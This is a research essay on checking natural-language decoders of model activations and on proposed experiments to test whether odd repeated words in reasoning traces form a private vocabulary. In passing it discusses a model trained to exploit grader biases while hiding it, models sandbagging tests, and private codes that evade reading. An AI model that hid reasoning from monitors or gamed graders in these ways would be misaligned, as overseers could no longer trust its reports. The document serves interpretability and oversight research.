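A decoder trained on human text will produce human words for any activation, even if no words fit it well. Suppose a network adds numbers by treating them as angles and computing with cosines, and someone asks the decoder how the network adds. "It adds the units and carries the 1" is a much more likely English sentence than one about cosines, so the decoder could give that answer without having found any carrying. Its fluency comes from its language training and is not evidence about the activation.

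The same problem affects the J-lens less obviously, because the lens labels each direction with the word it promotes. If a model uses "marinade" with a private meaning, the lens will show "marinade", and people will think of cooking.

Rebuilding an activation accurately from a description doesn't show that the description is true. Suppose an activation is correctly described as "a user in Leeds asks how to treat a limping brown dog". Changing "brown" to "white" makes the description false, but it would still pick out the same activation from many others. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured this effect. With 40 activations to choose from, true descriptions identified the right one 95.0% of the time, and descriptions with one claim falsified did so 94.9% of the time. Falsifying the claim increased the error in the rebuilt activation's direction by 0.06 degrees,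 while using a description of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more generally that identifying an activation is different from explaining it.

The two halves of an autoencoder could also develop a private code, since they train together and the second half only has to decode the first half's output. A tool meant for reading odd language could then produce text that is also hard to read.

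Any description of a model's internal reasoning is a hypothesis, and one way to test it is to check whether it predicts what the model will do on new inputs. For example, if a model adds numbers by carrying digits, it should make more mistakes on sums with many carries. Predictions based on the description should also be more accurate than those of someone who has seen only the prompt and the trace. Otherwise, the decoder that produced the description may just be restating the text.

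Researchers can also check a decoder's description by changing the activation. If the decoder describes the model as planning to fail a test, removing what the decoder identified should change both the plan and the model's behaviour, while changing an unrelated part of the activation should affect neither. Each claim in a description needs its own test, because a mostly true description can still contain a false detail.

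The third check is to use a model whose hidden aim is known. Anthropic trained one to exploit biases in the systems that graded its responses, and to hide that it was doing so. The J-lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" in this model even on prompts like "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a comparison model without the hidden aim. The logit lens showed neither word. Nanda was impressed, but warns that such training may keep a narrow topic active all the time, which would make the hidden aim easier to find than one that arose naturally.

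*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) also used tasks with checkable answers, such as whether a hint had misled the model or whether it had made something up without saying so. Performance on all the tasks improved early in the autoencoders' training, but longer training made performance on some of them worse. A developer who watched only the reconstruction error might therefore choose the wrong version of the autoencoder.

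The secrets in these tests all have ordinary names, such as "reward" or "a misleading hint". A harder test would use a language model that researchers had trained to add by rotation, after they had used the methods from the clock network to confirm that it adds this way. If the decoder described carrying digits, it would have failed by reporting a familiar human method instead of the one the model used.

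### A proposed test of repeated words

The sequence below is a proposed design, and its results are predictions. Suppose a model solving a maths problem writes "disclaim" twelve times and "marinade" once, then returns to plain English and gives the right answer. If the odd words are private vocabulary, the model's later reasoning depends on which words it wrote. If they provide extra computation, it depends only on the positions they occupy, and if they are vestigial, it depends on neither.

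To calibrate the tests, researchers would first train three copies of an open model. In the first, "marinade" would stand for a fact that the model needs later, such as the sign of the last result. The second would learn to use odd words as filler that allows more parallel computation, and the third would learn from traces with odd words inserted at random. If the tests can't distinguish these copies, running them on o3 would be pointless. Outsiders with enough computing power could do this step.

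**Guessing the meanings.** People would write a glossary of the odd words in half of the real traces, using the J-lens and an oracle. Other people would then use the glossary to predict what the model does next in the remaining traces, with the odd words either visible or blanked out. Better predictions with the words visible would suggest a private vocabulary but wouldn't prove it, because a meaningless verbal habit can also appear at predictable moments. This step requires access to raw traces, and the J-lens and the oracle require access to the model's weights.

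Researchers could change the odd words in a reasoning trace, have the model continue from there, and compare its answers with those from unedited traces. This requires a model that can resume from an edited trace.

Researchers would change the model's activations to control what information can enter and leave the positions of the words in the reasoning trace, while leaving the words themselves in place. This requires the model's weights.

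| Test | Private vocabulary | Extra computation | Vestigial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap "marinade" for another odd word | answers change as the glossary predicts | no change | no change |
| Cut twelve repeats to one | little change, unless the number has a meaning | accuracy falls | no change |
| Replace every odd word with a dot | accuracy falls | accuracy mostly holds | no change |
| Stop the odd positions from reading anything before them | accuracy mostly holds | accuracy falls | no change |
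| Copy in activations from the same passage in another problem | little carries over | the other problem's results sometimes carry over | nothing carries over |
| Stop later positions from reading the odd ones | accuracy falls | accuracy falls | no change |

The most useful comparison is between replacing the odd words and blocking access to the problem from their positions. If the words carry meaning for the model, later positions can still use the fact that it wrote "marinade", even if the activations there contain no information about the problem. If the model is instead using those positions for extra computation, the choice of word doesn't matter, but the computation needs access to the problem.

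Every test needs a control in which researchers make the same edit to ordinary words, because any edit may confuse the model. It also needs a large sample. If the model normally gets 70% of its answers right, 400 attempts per condition give a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points on the difference between two conditions, so a 5-point drop could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 attempts per condition, the standard error is about 1.4 points.

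Results may not fit any one column of the table. The first "disclaim" could carry a meaning even if the next eleven don't, so the researchers should also test each occurrence separately. If only the last test in the table lowers accuracy, the passage may be helping the model abandon a bad line of thought, as 1a3orn suggested, or accuracy may drop just because the model was trained with the passage there. Deleting the passage and retraining the model would help to distinguish these explanations.

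If the results suggest a private vocabulary, the researchers can replace "marinade" with its proposed English meaning and, for comparison, with a wrong one. If accuracy falls only with the wrong meaning, that would be much better evidence of a correct translation than a fluent explanation from a decoder.

Outsiders could run the whole sequence on an open model such as QwQ. For o3, they could do only the calibration, because OpenAI controls everything the other steps require. OpenAI could also repeat the tests on earlier checkpoints to see whether a word that began as a by-product later became useful.
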